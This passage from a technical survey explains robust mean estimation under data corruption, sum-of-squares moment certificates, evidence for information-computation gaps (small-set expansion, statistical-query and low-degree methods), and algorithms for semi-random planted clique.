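For fixed q, the resulting error is of order ε^(1−1/q), which matches the information-theoretic limit up to a constant factor. Kothari and Steurer compare each moment with the variance in its own direction, so unlike Lai and colleagues, they do not need the variance to be the same in every direction. Their algorithm also estimates the variance in every direction, with a relative error of order ε^(1−2/q). Hopkins and Li independently developed similar methods in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs* (2017) and also used them to separate mixtures of normal distributions.

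### Which distributions have certificates

Early proofs that certificates exist covered only a few types of distribution. Kothari and Steurer handled data with independent subgaussian coordinates, and stretched, rotated or shifted versions of such data. Other early results covered subgaussian distributions that look the same in every direction.

Kothari and Steinhardt extended the certificates to every distribution that satisfies a Poincaré inequality in *Better Agnostic Clustering Via Relaxed Tensor Norms* (2017). This inequality bounds the variance of any smooth function of the data by a constant σ² times the average squared size of the function's gradient. It rules out well-separated clusters, because a function could be flat within each cluster and still differ greatly between them.

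In Storozhenko's presentation, the fourth-moment certificate follows from an inequality about functions, the Poincaré inequality. Suppose the clean data have mean zero and identity covariance. The inequality then implies that the quadratic function Σ M_ij x_i x_j has variance at most 4σ² Σ M_ij². This bound minus the variance is a quadratic form in the coefficients M_ij that is never negative, so it is a sum of squares. Setting M_ij = v_i v_j for a unit vector v turns the function into ⟨x, v⟩², and the difference remains a sum of squares. Since the variance of ⟨x, v⟩² is the fourth moment minus 1, this certifies that the fourth moment is at most 4σ² + 1 in every direction.

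This argument does not cover some simple distributions. Suppose half of a population comes from a normal distribution with variance 0.5 in every direction, and the other half from one with variance 1.5. The mixture is subgaussian with identity covariance. In 400 dimensions, the squared distance from the mean is near 200 for half the points and near 600 for the rest. This squared distance is a quadratic function whose squared coefficients add up to 400, but its variance is about 40,000. The ratio of the variance to that sum grows with the dimension, so no fixed σ² works in every dimension.

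Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, removed the need for such special structure by proving that every subgaussian distribution has certifiably bounded moments of every even order. Many specialists had expected the opposite. If small-set expansion, a problem about networks, is hard, then for any fixed order one can construct distributions whose moments look subgaussian up to that order but whose fourth moments have no good certificate. This does not contradict the theorem, because a subgaussian distribution must have bounded moments of all orders, though the theorem needs bounds only up to an order slightly above d.

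The proof shows that the certificates exist without writing them down. If a certificate did not exist, some table of pretend averages, like those in the estimation algorithm, would make the moment too large, so it is enough to limit how large any such table can make it. A limit was already known for normal data. Michel Talagrand proved that, for any family of linear functions, the expected maximum over the family is at most a constant factor larger for subgaussian data than for normal data. The moments are not linear in the data, and the theorem fails for powers in general, but Diakonikolas and colleagues rewrote this particular problem in a linear form, which let them replace the subgaussian data with normal data.

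This theorem reduced the best known polynomial-time error for general subgaussian data from order √ε to order ε^(1−1/q) for any fixed q. Existing algorithms for estimation and several other problems use the assumption about the data only through the certificates, so no new algorithms were needed. In linear regression on corrupted subgaussian data, the errors of earlier efficient methods grew with the ratio between the largest and smallest variances of the inputs, but the new guarantee does not depend on this ratio. The theorem also improved the clustering of subgaussian groups, even when no data are corrupted.

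Estimating a mean accurately is sometimes easier without a certificate. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that, under certain conjectures, certifying the resilience of normally distributed data is harder than robustly estimating their mean.

They left open whether distributions with exponential tails also have certificates. Storozhenko's preprint, dated 6 October 2026, gives a proof that log-concave distributions do, including the exponential distribution and uniform distributions on convex bodies. Other researchers have had little time to check it. The proof splits a log-concave distribution into a random collection of more tightly concentrated ones. Each is subgaussian, so the 2024 theorem provides a certificate for its moments. The proof then combines these certificates into one for the original distribution.

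Dimension-free certificates already existed for fourth moments of log-concave data, but the best available certificates for higher moments were too large by a factor of order (log d)^(1/4) because they relied on a Poincaré inequality. The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture, a famous unproved conjecture in geometry, would have allowed that factor to be removed. Storozhenko removes it without the conjecture. The improvement matters more for theory than for practice, since (log d)^(1/4) is only about 1.9 even when the dimension d is one million.

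### Data with only a few bounded moments

Many datasets have tails too heavy for any of these classes. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, assume only that the q-th moments are bounded for one even number q. They prove that a certificate always exists for a bound larger by a factor of d^(1/4−1/(2q)). The estimation algorithm's error grows by the same factor.

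The 2-to-q norm in the title is defined for a matrix X, whose rows here are the data points. It is the maximum, over unit vectors v, of the q-th root of the sum of |⟨x, v⟩|^q over the data points x. Its q-th power, divided by the number of points, is the largest q-th moment of the data in any direction.

For q = 4, Hopkins and Tiegel assign each direction v a d × d matrix whose (i, j) entry is the average of x_i x_j over the data, with each point weighted by ⟨x, v⟩². The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least the fourth moment along v, but it is hard to bound for all v at once. They instead use the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which they can bound by further eigenvalue calculations. This quantity can exceed the largest eigenvalue by a factor of up to √d. Since the moment bound contains B⁴, the corresponding factor for B is at most d^(1/8). At d = 400 this is 2.1,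 compared with 4.5 for the simplest eigenvalue method, whose factor is d^(1/4).

The resulting error for q = 4 is of order ε^(3/4) × d^(1/8). At ε = 1 per cent and d = 400, ignoring constants, this is 0.067, compared with 0.1 for √ε and 0.032 for the information-theoretic limit. The advantage over √ε disappears when d reaches 1/ε², which is 10,000 with 1 per cent false points and 400 with 5 per cent. When d is below this threshold, assumptions about higher moments reduce the error further, but the threshold is the same for every q.

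The table compares the errors under ε-corruption, omitting constant factors and assuming large enough samples. Except in the last row, the algorithm is given only an upper bound on the covariance.

| Assumption about the clean data | Information-theoretic error | Best known efficient error | Source of the efficient result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | √ε | √ε | Diakonikolas and Kane |
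| Bounded q-th moments only | ε^(1−1/q) | the smaller of √ε and d^(1/4−1/(2q)) × ε^(1−1/q) | Hopkins and Tiegel |
| Certifiably bounded q-th moments | ε^(1−1/q) | ε^(1−1/q) | Kothari and Steurer |
| Log-concave | ε log(1/ε) | ε^(1−1/q) for any fixed q | Storozhenko |
| Subgaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | ε^(1−1/q) for any fixed q | Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) |
| Normal, with known identity covariance | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | Diakonikolas and Kane |

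### The cost of higher moments

Although ε^(1−1/q) approaches ε as q increases, the constant in front of it also grows, like √q for subgaussian data and like q for log-concave data. When 1 per cent of the points are false (ε = 0.01), the subgaussian bound, ignoring other constants, is 0.14 for q = 2, 0.063 for q = 4, 0.050 for q = 8 and 0.053 for q = 16, so raising q beyond about 8 doesn't help. The log-concave bound is lowest at about q = 4. Using higher moments than these lowers the bounds only when ε is much smaller.

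The certificate algorithms also require far more data, because the q-th moments of the samples must be close to those of the distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues put the number of samples at about d^(q/2). For 400 coordinates, this is 160,000 samples at q = 4 and 26 billion at q = 8. They prove that about d^1.5/ε + d/ε² samples are enough for resilience, or 4.8 million at ε = 1 per cent, and they believed the true requirement was lower. An algorithm with unlimited time could therefore reach the q = 8 error rate with a small fraction of the data that the certificate method needs. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that the extra samples are unavoidable for a broad family of efficient algorithms.

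The running time grows similarly. Hopkins and Tiegel give it as (nd)^O(q), where the exponent is at most a constant multiple of q, so it is polynomial for each fixed q but increases quickly with q. Even certifying the fourth moments of one fixed dataset with 400 coordinates involves a table of more than six billion entries, with a row and a column for each of the 80,200 products of pairs of coordinates. The estimation algorithm must also treat the data points as unknowns.

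Hopkins and Tiegel bound the 2-to-q norm much faster, in about n²d² + nd³ steps. Their method checks a short list of directions, including the coordinate axes and the directions of the data points, and guarantees that no other direction can be much worse. But the bound is not a sum-of-squares certificate, and they leave open whether robust estimators can use it. Another approach is to study why a sum-of-squares algorithm works, then design a faster eigenvalue-based algorithm for the same problem. *SoS Degree Reduction with Applications to Clustering and Robust Moment Estimation* (2021) describes several examples of this approach, each tailored to a particular problem, but instead seeks savings that leave the standard sum-of-squares algorithm unchanged. Diakonikolas and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could achieve error of order ε^(3/4) for subgaussian data with about d² samples, in little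 more time than it takes to read them.

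## What evidence is there that the remaining gaps cannot be closed?

Efficient algorithms still fall short of the information-theoretic limit in two main cases. For data with bounded fourth moments and unknown covariance, an error of order ε^(3/4) is possible, but in high dimensions efficient algorithms only reach √ε. For normal data with known covariance, an error of order ε is possible, but efficient algorithms only reach ε√log(1/ε).

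Nobody has proved that either gap is permanent. An unconditional proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if they were equal, polynomial-time algorithms could replace the exhaustive searches that reach the limits. Wein (2025) accepts in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, a survey of such gaps, that the tools for a definitive proof don't exist.

Researchers have no proof that the remaining gaps cannot be closed, so they rely on two weaker kinds of evidence. One is a reduction from a problem believed to be hard. It applies to every efficient algorithm, but it is only as convincing as the belief that the problem is hard. The other is an unconditional proof that a particular family of algorithms fails, which leaves open whether an algorithm outside the family succeeds. The most studied families are statistical-query algorithms, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares proofs.

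Hopkins and Li point out that most reductions from NP-hard problems produce contrived inputs that violate the assumptions an algorithm designer would make, so the designer can ignore them. Hopkins and Li devote most of their paper to showing that their own hard datasets are well behaved.

### From a network to a dataset

The evidence starts from a problem about networks. In a network where every node has the same number of links, the expansion of a group of nodes is the probability that a random link from a random member leads outside the group. A village whose residents have 99 per cent of their friendships with each other has expansion 0.01. If links are placed at random, any small group has expansion close to 1, because nearly every link leads out of it.

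In 2010, Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proposed the small-set expansion hypothesis. Roughly, the hypothesis is that it is hard to tell whether a large network contains a small group of nodes with few links to the rest. More precisely, for every small number η there is a fraction ε for which two cases are NP-hard to tell apart: every group containing a fraction ε of the nodes has expansion at least 1 − η, or some group of that size has expansion at most η. The hypothesis is unproved, though much of the theory of approximation algorithms uses it.

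Hopkins and Li turn the network into a dataset with one point per node. They take the matrix that describes a random walk on the network and keep its eigenvectors with eigenvalue at least 1/2. Each eigenvector gives every node a number, which, suitably scaled, is one of the node's coordinates. These numbers change slowly along links, so nodes that a random walk tends to keep together get similar numbers. One coordinate is the same for every node. In all other directions, the data have variance exactly 1 for any network.

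Hopkins and Li show that the mean of the points in a nearly isolated group is at least √((1/2 − η)/ε) from the origin. If the group contains 1 per cent of the nodes (ε = 0.01) and η is tiny, this lower bound is about 7, and the maximum possible distance for any group of that size is 10. If every small group expands well, all their means lie much closer to the origin. The proof is by contradiction. A random walk started inside a group whose mean is far from the origin would spread so slowly that it would eventually reveal a small set with low expansion, but by assumption no such set exists.

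The isolated group shows up in the fourth moment but not in the variance, which is 1 in both cases. If 1 per cent of the points lie at an average distance of 7 in one direction, they contribute at least 0.01 × 7⁴, or 24, to the fourth moment in that direction. This contribution grows without limit as the group gets smaller. An algorithm that could bound fourth moments to within a constant factor would therefore solve the network problem, as Boaz Barak and colleagues had already proved in 2012.

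Hopkins and Li strengthened this result by replacing each data point with a scaled sum of several randomly chosen points, which makes the harmless case look almost normal. Suppose the isolated group contains one node in 10,000, so its points lie about 70 from the centre on average. Adding 100 random points and dividing by 10 keeps the variance at 1. About 1 per cent of the sums include a point from the group, which moves them about 7 from the centre, so the fourth moment is still at least 24. If there is no isolated group, the summing smooths the data, and all moments up to any chosen order are as small as those of subgaussian data, up to constants. It is therefore hard to distinguish data with a large fourth moment from data whose first 100 moments, say, are all well behaved.

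The number of moments must be fixed in advance because controlling more of them requires a smaller group and longer sums, and the number of points in the final dataset grows like n^(1/ε), where n is the number of nodes. Under the hypothesis, certification is hard when a fixed number of moments are well behaved, however large that number is. The 2024 theorem on subgaussian data makes certification feasible when all moments are well behaved. Neither result covers data whose moments are well behaved up to an order that grows with the dimension but stays below it.

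### Hard to certify, or hard to estimate?

The reduction shows that certifying moments is hard under the hypothesis, so the certificate algorithms cannot be extended to all data with bounded moments. Estimating the mean might still be tractable with a different kind of algorithm that does not need the certificate.

This possibility is worth taking seriously because some data have moments that are hard to certify, under the hypothesis, but a mean that is easy to estimate. The hard datasets have variance 1 in every direction that matters, and when clean data are known to have this property, the filter achieves error below √ε without a certificate.

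Hopkins and Li also have a result that covers all efficient algorithms, but it needs a stronger conjecture, which they call the unique small-set expansion hypothesis. In the case with an isolated group, this hypothesis adds a promise that every group of the same size that shares no members with the isolated one expands well. Under the hypothesis, the problem remains NP-hard even with this promise.

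The promise lets them treat the isolated group as the false points. Suppose again that the group contains 1 per cent of the nodes and its mean is 7 from the centre. The other points are resilient, meaning that deleting a small share of them barely moves their mean. Their mean is about 0.07 from the mean of the whole dataset. If the network has no isolated group, the whole dataset is resilient, and the mean of any 99 per cent of it is almost the same as the overall mean. An algorithm whose error was well below 0.07 could therefore solve the network problem by checking whether its estimate was close to the overall mean. Since √ε is 0.1 here, no efficient algorithm can do much better than √ε for all resilient data if the conjecture is true.

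The filter accepts variances of up to 1. In the direction of the isolated group, the clean points have a variance of only about 0.5, and the false points raise the total to exactly 1, so the filter misses the group.

The stronger conjecture has had little scrutiny. Hopkins and Li did not know of anyone who had considered it before, or of any technique that could refute it, and they thought it might be equivalent to the original. Their result also covers only resilience. To extend it to bounded moments, they would have to follow a random walk for about log n steps, and they could not rule out that the walk would enter the isolated group and invalidate the calculation. So for data with bounded moments, their paper gives evidence only against the current method.

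The small-set expansion reduction rules out certificates that are accurate to within a constant factor, but not ones that are too large by a factor that grows with the dimension, such as the d^(1/8) that Hopkins and Tiegel later achieved. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor much smaller than 2^√(log n), where n is now the number of data points, but this grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Nobody knows whether a factor such as d^(0.001) is achievable. Hopkins and Tiegel think that achieving every fixed positive power of d, however small, would be a major breakthrough, because it would also give much better algorithms for small-set expansion.

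There is an unconditional bound for sum-of-squares proofs. To certify fourth moments to within a factor of d^(1/p), the standard method needs proofs of degree p, up to factors of log p. Certifying them to within a constant factor would require the degree to grow almost as fast as log d. The computation would then take more than polynomial time, though it might still take only about d^(log d) steps, far fewer than 2^d. The bound does not apply to algorithms that don't use sum-of-squares proofs.

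### Algorithms that see only averages

A statistical-query algorithm chooses a function, such as the square of the third coordinate, and receives its average over the distribution to within a tolerance τ, without access to individual data points. Estimating an average this accurately takes about 1/τ² samples, so needing an extremely small tolerance corresponds to needing an enormous dataset. The filter fits this model because it uses only means, variances and the share of points beyond a threshold. A lower bound in the model proves that any statistical-query algorithm for the problem needs either too many queries or too small a tolerance.

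In 2017, Diakonikolas, Kane and Alistair Stewart proved a bound of this type for the mean of corrupted normal data. Hopkins and Li take it as a sign that the gap between the best possible error and the best error an efficient algorithm can achieve is probably inherent. They write the latter as ε log(1/ε), which is the rate for learning a normal distribution with unknown covariance. If only the mean is unknown, the bound cannot be that high, because the filter achieves ε√log(1/ε) using only averages.

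Bounds like this rely on corruption hidden in a single direction. The adversary described earlier shifts the mean by 0.22 in one direction while keeping the variance there at 1. In all other directions the data are exactly normal, so an algorithm that uses only means and variances cannot distinguish the data from an ordinary normal distribution with the wrong mean.

The third moment would reveal this adversary's changes. In the hidden direction, the average cubed deviation from the observed mean is about −0.43, whereas for a normal distribution it is 0. A more careful adversary therefore matches the third moment too, then the fourth, and so on, though this reduces how far it can shift the mean. An algorithm then has to check ever higher moments to find the direction, and a table of k-th moments has about d^k entries.

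This gap is small in practice. Even when only one point in a million is false, ε√log(1/ε) is less than four times ε. The gap also shrinks to at most a constant factor when the adversary can only add points.

Statistical-query lower bounds cannot show that closing the larger gap, the one for bounded moments, is computationally hard. Hopkins and Li explain that a simple statistical-query algorithm already reaches the information-theoretic limit of ε^(1−1/q) for any fixed q, with a polynomial number of queries and a reasonable tolerance. For q = 4, for example, it could query the average of every product of four coordinates. With 400 coordinates, that is about 1.1 billion averages, which together determine the fourth moment in every direction. The algorithm must then find the direction in which the fourth moment is largest, and the only known way takes exponential time. The statistical-query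 model leaves out the time this search takes because it counts only queries and their tolerance.

### Low-degree polynomials

The low-degree method applies to tests that distinguish data containing a hidden pattern from data without one. Each test is a polynomial in all the entries of the dataset. For example, the number of triangles in a network is a polynomial of degree 3, because each possible triangle contributes the product of three entries, one for each link. The polynomial's advantage is the difference between its average values with and without the pattern, divided by its standard deviation without the pattern. If no polynomial of degree k has a large advantage, every test of that degree fails by this measure.

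That result is a theorem, but extending it to all efficient algorithms is a conjecture, which Hopkins formulated in his 2018 thesis. Polynomials of degree around log d can approximate most standard methods, including those based on eigenvalues. If polynomials of much higher degree also fail, researchers take this as evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, or at least none that tolerates noise. Wein considers the method's predictions generally reliable but warns against overconfidence in them.

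One of its successes is sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a few informative coordinates in noisy data. In Wein's version, the data are normal with variance 1, except that the variance is 1 + β in one hidden direction involving only k coordinates. With about N samples and N coordinates, exhaustive search finds the direction once β exceeds about √(k/N). When β is below 1, the known efficient algorithms need it to exceed about k/√N. For N = 10,000 and k = 50, these thresholds are about 0.07 and 0.5.

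The same difficulty arises in robust sparse mean estimation, where the true mean is zero in all but k unknown coordinates. False points that move the mean by Δ add variance of about Δ²/ε in that direction. To reduce the error to about ε, an algorithm has to detect extra variance of about ε in a direction that involves few coordinates. If the thresholds for sparse principal component analysis carry over, detecting it takes about k/ε² samples with unlimited time but about k²/ε² with an efficient algorithm, ignoring logarithms. For k = 20 and ε = 5 per cent, that is 8,000 samples compared with 160,000. An algorithm that ignored the sparsity would need about 4 million if there were 10,000 coordinates. This gap is in the amount of data, so enough samples can close it. Hopkins and Li note that statistical-query lower bounds exist for this problem as well.

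Low-degree evidence also suggests a gap in private estimation. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, study how accurately a normal mean can be estimated under differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one person's record barely alters the distribution of the output. For a fixed level of privacy, the extra error is about d/n with unlimited time and (d/n)^(3/4) for their efficient algorithm. With 100 samples per coordinate, these are about 0.01 and 0.03, both smaller than the ordinary sampling error of 0.1. They argue that no efficient algorithm can do better if its failure probability must be exponentially small in d. They reduce from a problem that low-degree polynomials cannot solve, so their argument assumes that no other efficient algorithm can solve it either.

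### Where the low-degree method goes wrong

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) presents an easy problem that the low-degree method classifies as hard. Robust subspace recovery is the task of finding an unknown line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set through the origin when some of the points lie on it and the rest are scattered through the whole space. In the simplest version, the flat set is just the origin, and the task is to decide whether an unusual number of points lie there.

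Suppose there are 920 samples with 10,000 coordinates each, and the pattern, if present, puts 1 per cent of the distribution at the origin. About nine samples will then be exactly zero if the pattern is present, and none if it is absent. A program can check this in the time it takes to read the data. Yet Jia and Vijayaraghavan prove that no polynomial of degree up to a limit that grows like √d/log d, where d is the number of coordinates, has a large advantage in telling the two cases apart. This limit is far above log d, the degree at which such a failure is already enough for a problem to count as intractable under the method.

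The reason is how they scatter the other points. For each point they draw a random scale λ from a normal distribution, and then draw all its coordinates from a normal distribution with standard deviation |λ|. Some points are therefore much closer to the origin than others. If every point had scale 1, the squared distance from the origin would be 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 141. A point at the origin would be 71 standard deviations from the average, so a degree-2 polynomial would detect it. With random scales, the average is still 10,000 but the standard deviation is about 14,000, so a point at the origin is only 0.7 standard deviations away.

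Raising the polynomial's degree doesn't help much. Jia and Vijayaraghavan show that the value of any degree-k polynomial at the origin is within about √k standard deviations of its average, so moving 1 per cent of the points to the origin shifts the average by at most about √k/100 standard deviations. Over the samples, the squares of these shifts add up to roughly 920k/10,000, which stays below 1 until k is about 10. A low-degree polynomial changes too gradually to single out a tiny region, whereas a program can check directly whether a point is in it.

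Other exceptions to the low-degree method were already known. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve linear equations, can solve some problems on which low-degree polynomials fail, but defenders of the method could set these cases aside because a little random noise ruins the algorithm. They can't set the new example aside for that reason, since its algorithm still succeeds if every point moves slightly or if ordinary points replace some of those in the pattern. In 2025, Buhai and colleagues had also used error-correcting codes to build a counterexample to one precise version of the conjecture. Hopkins's original conjecture assumed that, without a pattern, the entries of the data are independent. The random scales in the new example violate this assumption, so the example counts against the much wider way researchers have since used the method, not against the original conjecture.

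Statistical-query algorithms can solve the version with points at the origin using a single query for the share of points near zero. They may fail when the points lie on an unknown line. A simple algorithm for that version looks for two samples that lie almost on the same line through the origin, which requires comparing individual points. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that no efficient statistical-query algorithm exists for this version.

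In 2013, Moritz Hardt and Ankur Moitra used small-set expansion to argue that a general version of subspace recovery is intractable. The spread of their hard datasets differs exponentially between directions, and Hopkins and Li contrast this with the well-behaved data in their own reductions. The efficient algorithms for subspace recovery rely on the scattered points being spread out enough that they rarely fall near a common subspace by chance.

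The new counterexample does not provide a better algorithm for corrupted normal data, because it relies on a noticeable share of the points sitting in a region where other points almost never fall. In the hard examples for normal data, the distribution is non-normal in only one direction and normal in all the others, so there is no such cluster to find. Jia and Vijayaraghavan themselves describe the problem of finding one hidden non-normal direction as believed to be hard. But that belief rests largely on statistical-query and low-degree bounds, and their example shows that low-degree polynomials can fail on a problem that has a simple, noise-tolerant solution.

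## Can demanding robustness remove the gap between the possible and the efficient?

An information-computation gap may exist only because the problem is idealised. With unlimited time, an algorithm can exploit every regularity in the model, including ones that real data lack. If an adversary could disturb those regularities, the best achievable result might fall to the level that efficient algorithms already reach. Steinhardt (2018), in *Does robustness imply tractability?*, examined this idea for the planted clique problem, perhaps the most famous example of such a gap.

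### A group hidden in a random network

A clique is a group of nodes in which every pair is linked. To plant one, take n nodes and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to link it. Then pick k nodes at random and add every missing link between them. The task is to find those k nodes.

Chance alone produces cliques of up to about 2 log₂ n nodes, or about 40 in a network of a million nodes. A planted clique somewhat larger than this is almost certainly the largest one, so an exhaustive search would find it. But a million nodes contain about 10^192 groups of 40, far too many to check one by one.

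The simplest efficient method counts each node's links. In a network of a million nodes, a typical node has about 500,000 links, with chance variation of about 500 either way. Members of a clique of 10,000 have about 5,000 extra links, which gives them the most links in the network, but members of a clique of 1,000 have only about 500 extra, which is within the ordinary variation. Methods based on eigenvectors combine many such weak signals and can find cliques as small as about √n, or 1,000 nodes in this network.

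The constant in front of √n keeps falling. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds cliques of 0.33√n nodes in about n^2.37 steps. Smaller fractions of √n are also possible, but each halving of the clique size raises the exponent in the running time by almost 1. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques whose size grows more slowly than √n. Statistical-query algorithms, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares proofs all provably fail once the clique is smaller than √n by a factor of a fixed power of n.

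### An adversary who controls the rest of the network

These algorithms are easy to mislead, because adding k links to a node outside the clique can push it into the list of best-connected nodes. Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property*, note that changing about k² links is enough to break the simple methods, even if none touches the clique. For a clique of 1,000 in a network of a million, that is about a million changes among 500 billion pairs of nodes.

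Letting the adversary choose the whole network would make the problem hopeless. For any small ε, it is NP-hard to find a clique of n^ε nodes even in networks that contain one of n^(1−ε). Semi-random models are a compromise in which chance decides some of the input and an adversary decides the rest. (Massart noise, where an adversary picks each example's chance of a wrong label up to some cap, applies the same idea to classification.)

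In 1995, Avrim Blum and Joel Spencer proposed an adversary who can only delete links outside the clique. *Improved Certificates for Independence Number in Semirandom Hypergraphs* (2026) points out that these deletions break the classical eigenvector method, even though they seem to help because the planted clique remains the largest. Methods based on semidefinite programming still succeed for planted cliques of size about √n.

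Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian introduced a much stronger adversary in 2001, who can also add links. Steinhardt's reason for preferring this kind of model is that real social networks have many communities, as well as hubs that know everyone but belong to no community. A single clique in uniform noise has neither. His version has three rules:

- Every pair of nodes inside the clique has a link.
- A fair coin decides each pair with one node inside the clique and one outside.
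- The adversary decides every pair with both nodes outside, after seeing the coin tosses.

With a clique of 1,000 in a network of a million, the adversary controls 99.8 per cent of all pairs. Feige and Kilian's adversary can also delete links between the clique and the rest. Steinhardt leaves this power out because he wants to prove that recovery is impossible, and an impossibility proof for the weaker adversary also applies to the stronger one.

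The goal also has to change, because an adversary can build a second clique as large as the planted one, and then nobody can tell which was planted. Steinhardt therefore gives the algorithm one randomly chosen member of the planted clique, and the algorithm must find the others. In later papers, the algorithm must instead output a list of about n/k cliques that includes the planted one.

### How decoys hide a small clique

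Steinhardt proved that no algorithm, however slow, can recover even a small part of the clique when k is far below √n. The adversary prevents recovery by creating decoy cliques that overlap with the planted one.

Suppose the network has a million nodes and the clique has about 50. Place each node in its own random cell of a grid with 20,000 rows and 20,000 columns, so that every row and column holds about 50 nodes. Link all nodes that share a row or a column, and link each remaining pair at random with probability slightly below one half, to keep the total number of links normal. Every node now belongs to two cliques, its row and its column. If the planted clique is one of the rows, knowing one of its members doesn't help identify it, because that member's column looks just like its row.

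This network breaks the second rule, because an outsider who shares a column with a clique member is always linked to that member, when a fair coin should have decided the link. The adversary avoids this by waiting for the coin tosses and then choosing a cell for each outsider that fits the links that outsider received. The resulting network obeys all three rules and is almost impossible to distinguish from the grid network. Ignoring constants, the total variation distance between the two is at most (k/√n)³, or about 0.0001 in this example.

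With two cliques per node, a guesser would still have a 50 per cent chance of being right. Steinhardt's full proof adds diagonals of different slopes, any two of which cross in at most one cell, so that each node belongs to about √n/k cliques. In the example, that is about 20 cliques, again ignoring constants, so the chance of guessing correctly falls to 5 per cent.

Larger cliques are harder to hide. Suppose the planted clique has 10,000 members. A decoy containing 9 of them would need 9,991 outsiders all linked to the same 9 members, and the coin tosses almost never produce that many. An exhaustive search can apply the same limit to every candidate, so that no two share more than 8 nodes. Only a little over 100 such cliques fit into a million nodes, and the decoys among them can contain fewer than 900 of the planted clique's members in total, so a randomly chosen member usually belongs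 to no decoy.

Steinhardt used this kind of argument to show that an algorithm with unlimited time can recover the whole clique when k is well above √(n log n). The information-theoretic limit therefore lies between √n and √(n log n), or roughly between 1,000 and 3,700 for a million nodes. He conjectured that the higher figure is correct. Either way, requiring robustness raises the limit from about 40 to around the size at which efficient algorithms for the purely random problem begin to work.

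### Efficient algorithms catch up

No efficient algorithm was yet known that could withstand the adversary at that size. Feige and Kilian's polynomial-time algorithm worked only for cliques that contain a fixed fraction of all the nodes. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), which studies estimation when most of the data may be false, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for much smaller cliques. Its general method recovers cliques of about n^(2/3) × log^(1/3) n nodes. The method treats the network as about n data points with k coordinates each and uses only their variances. Fourth moments would help, but estimating them requires about k² points, and there are only about n.

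McKenzie, Mehta and Trevisan (2018), in *A New Algorithm for the Robust Semi-random Independent Set Problem*, removed the logarithmic factor and allowed the adversary to delete links between the clique and the rest of the graph. In the clique version of their method, a semidefinite program assigns each node an arrow of length 1. Any two nodes that aren't linked must get perpendicular arrows, and within that constraint the program maximizes the total similarity of the arrows' directions. If the clique members' arrows were spread out, bringing them together would increase this total, so they nearly coincide in the best solution.

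Buhai, Kothari and Steurer (2022) explained in *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* why progress had stopped at n^(2/3). An algorithm of this type needs a certificate that any other clique of size k shares at most ℓ nodes with the planted one, and it then works for k above about √(nℓ). Eigenvalue methods can certify only ℓ ≈ n/k, so they need k of at least about n^(2/3). Higher-degree sum-of-squares certificates reduce ℓ to n^ε for any fixed ε > 0. The resulting algorithm handles cliques of n^(1/2+ε) nodes, but the exponent in its running time grows like 1/ε.

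Błasiok and colleagues then found a much simpler algorithm that needs no certificate. Each node's links form a list of n entries, with +1 for a link and −1 for no link. Two clique members both have +1 in the k clique positions and unrelated entries elsewhere, so multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a total of k, give or take about √n. For a member and an ordinary outsider, the total is about 0. One could therefore pick a random node and collect every node whose total with it is close to k.

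The adversary can spoil this by adjusting an outsider's links so that its list matches those of up to about n²/k² members, which could be all of them when k = 10,000 and n is a million. The algorithm of Błasiok and colleagues instead picks three nodes and multiplies their lists together. If all three are members, the product still has +1 in every clique position and random entries elsewhere, so it works like a member's list. There are about 170 billion possible triples of members, but an outsider can match only about 10,000 of them, so for a typical triple hardly any outsiders pass the test. Three randomly picked nodes all fall in the clique about once in a million tries, so the algorithm repeats the procedure about a million times and removes redundant candidates at the end.

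Their proof covers cliques larger than about √n × log² n, and the algorithm runs in time about n^2.87. In *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (2025), Guruswami and Wang kept the algorithm and improved the analysis. They used a technique from Mary Wootters's work on error-correcting codes to show that the same limit on matching triples holds for cliques as small as a constant multiple of √(n log n), the size at which Steinhardt's exhaustive search succeeds.

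The table gives the clique sizes with constants omitted, which makes the last column only a rough guide.

| Source | Clique size needed | Covers deleted links between clique and rest? | Size for a million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | n^(2/3) × log^(1/3) n | No | 24,000 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | n^(2/3) | Yes | 10,000 |
| Buhai and colleagues | n^(1/2+ε) | Yes | 4,000 for ε = 0.1 |
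| Błasiok and colleagues | √n × log² n | No | 190,000 |
| Guruswami and Wang | √(n log n) | No | 3,700 |

By this rough count, the 2024 bound, with its log² n factor, improves on n^(2/3) only for networks with more than about 10^20 nodes. The 2025 bound replaces that factor with √(log n) and already improves on n^(2/3) for networks with a million nodes.

The greedy algorithm relies on restricted isometry, a property that random links almost always have and that keeps the lists of different triples from lining up too closely. Researchers conjecture that certifying this property at the required strength is intractable. The algorithm does not have to certify it, much as one can estimate the mean of corrupted normal data without certifying that the clean data are resilient.

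Certificates seem necessary for these methods when the adversary can also delete links between the clique and the rest of the graph. Exhaustive search still succeeds at size √(n log n), but the best polynomial-time guarantee comes from Buhai and colleagues, who also give low-degree evidence that their certificates are hard to improve. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the deletions may actually raise the size at which efficient recovery becomes possible. If so, a gap would reappear, but it would be smaller than any fixed power of n.

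### Robustness can also create a gap

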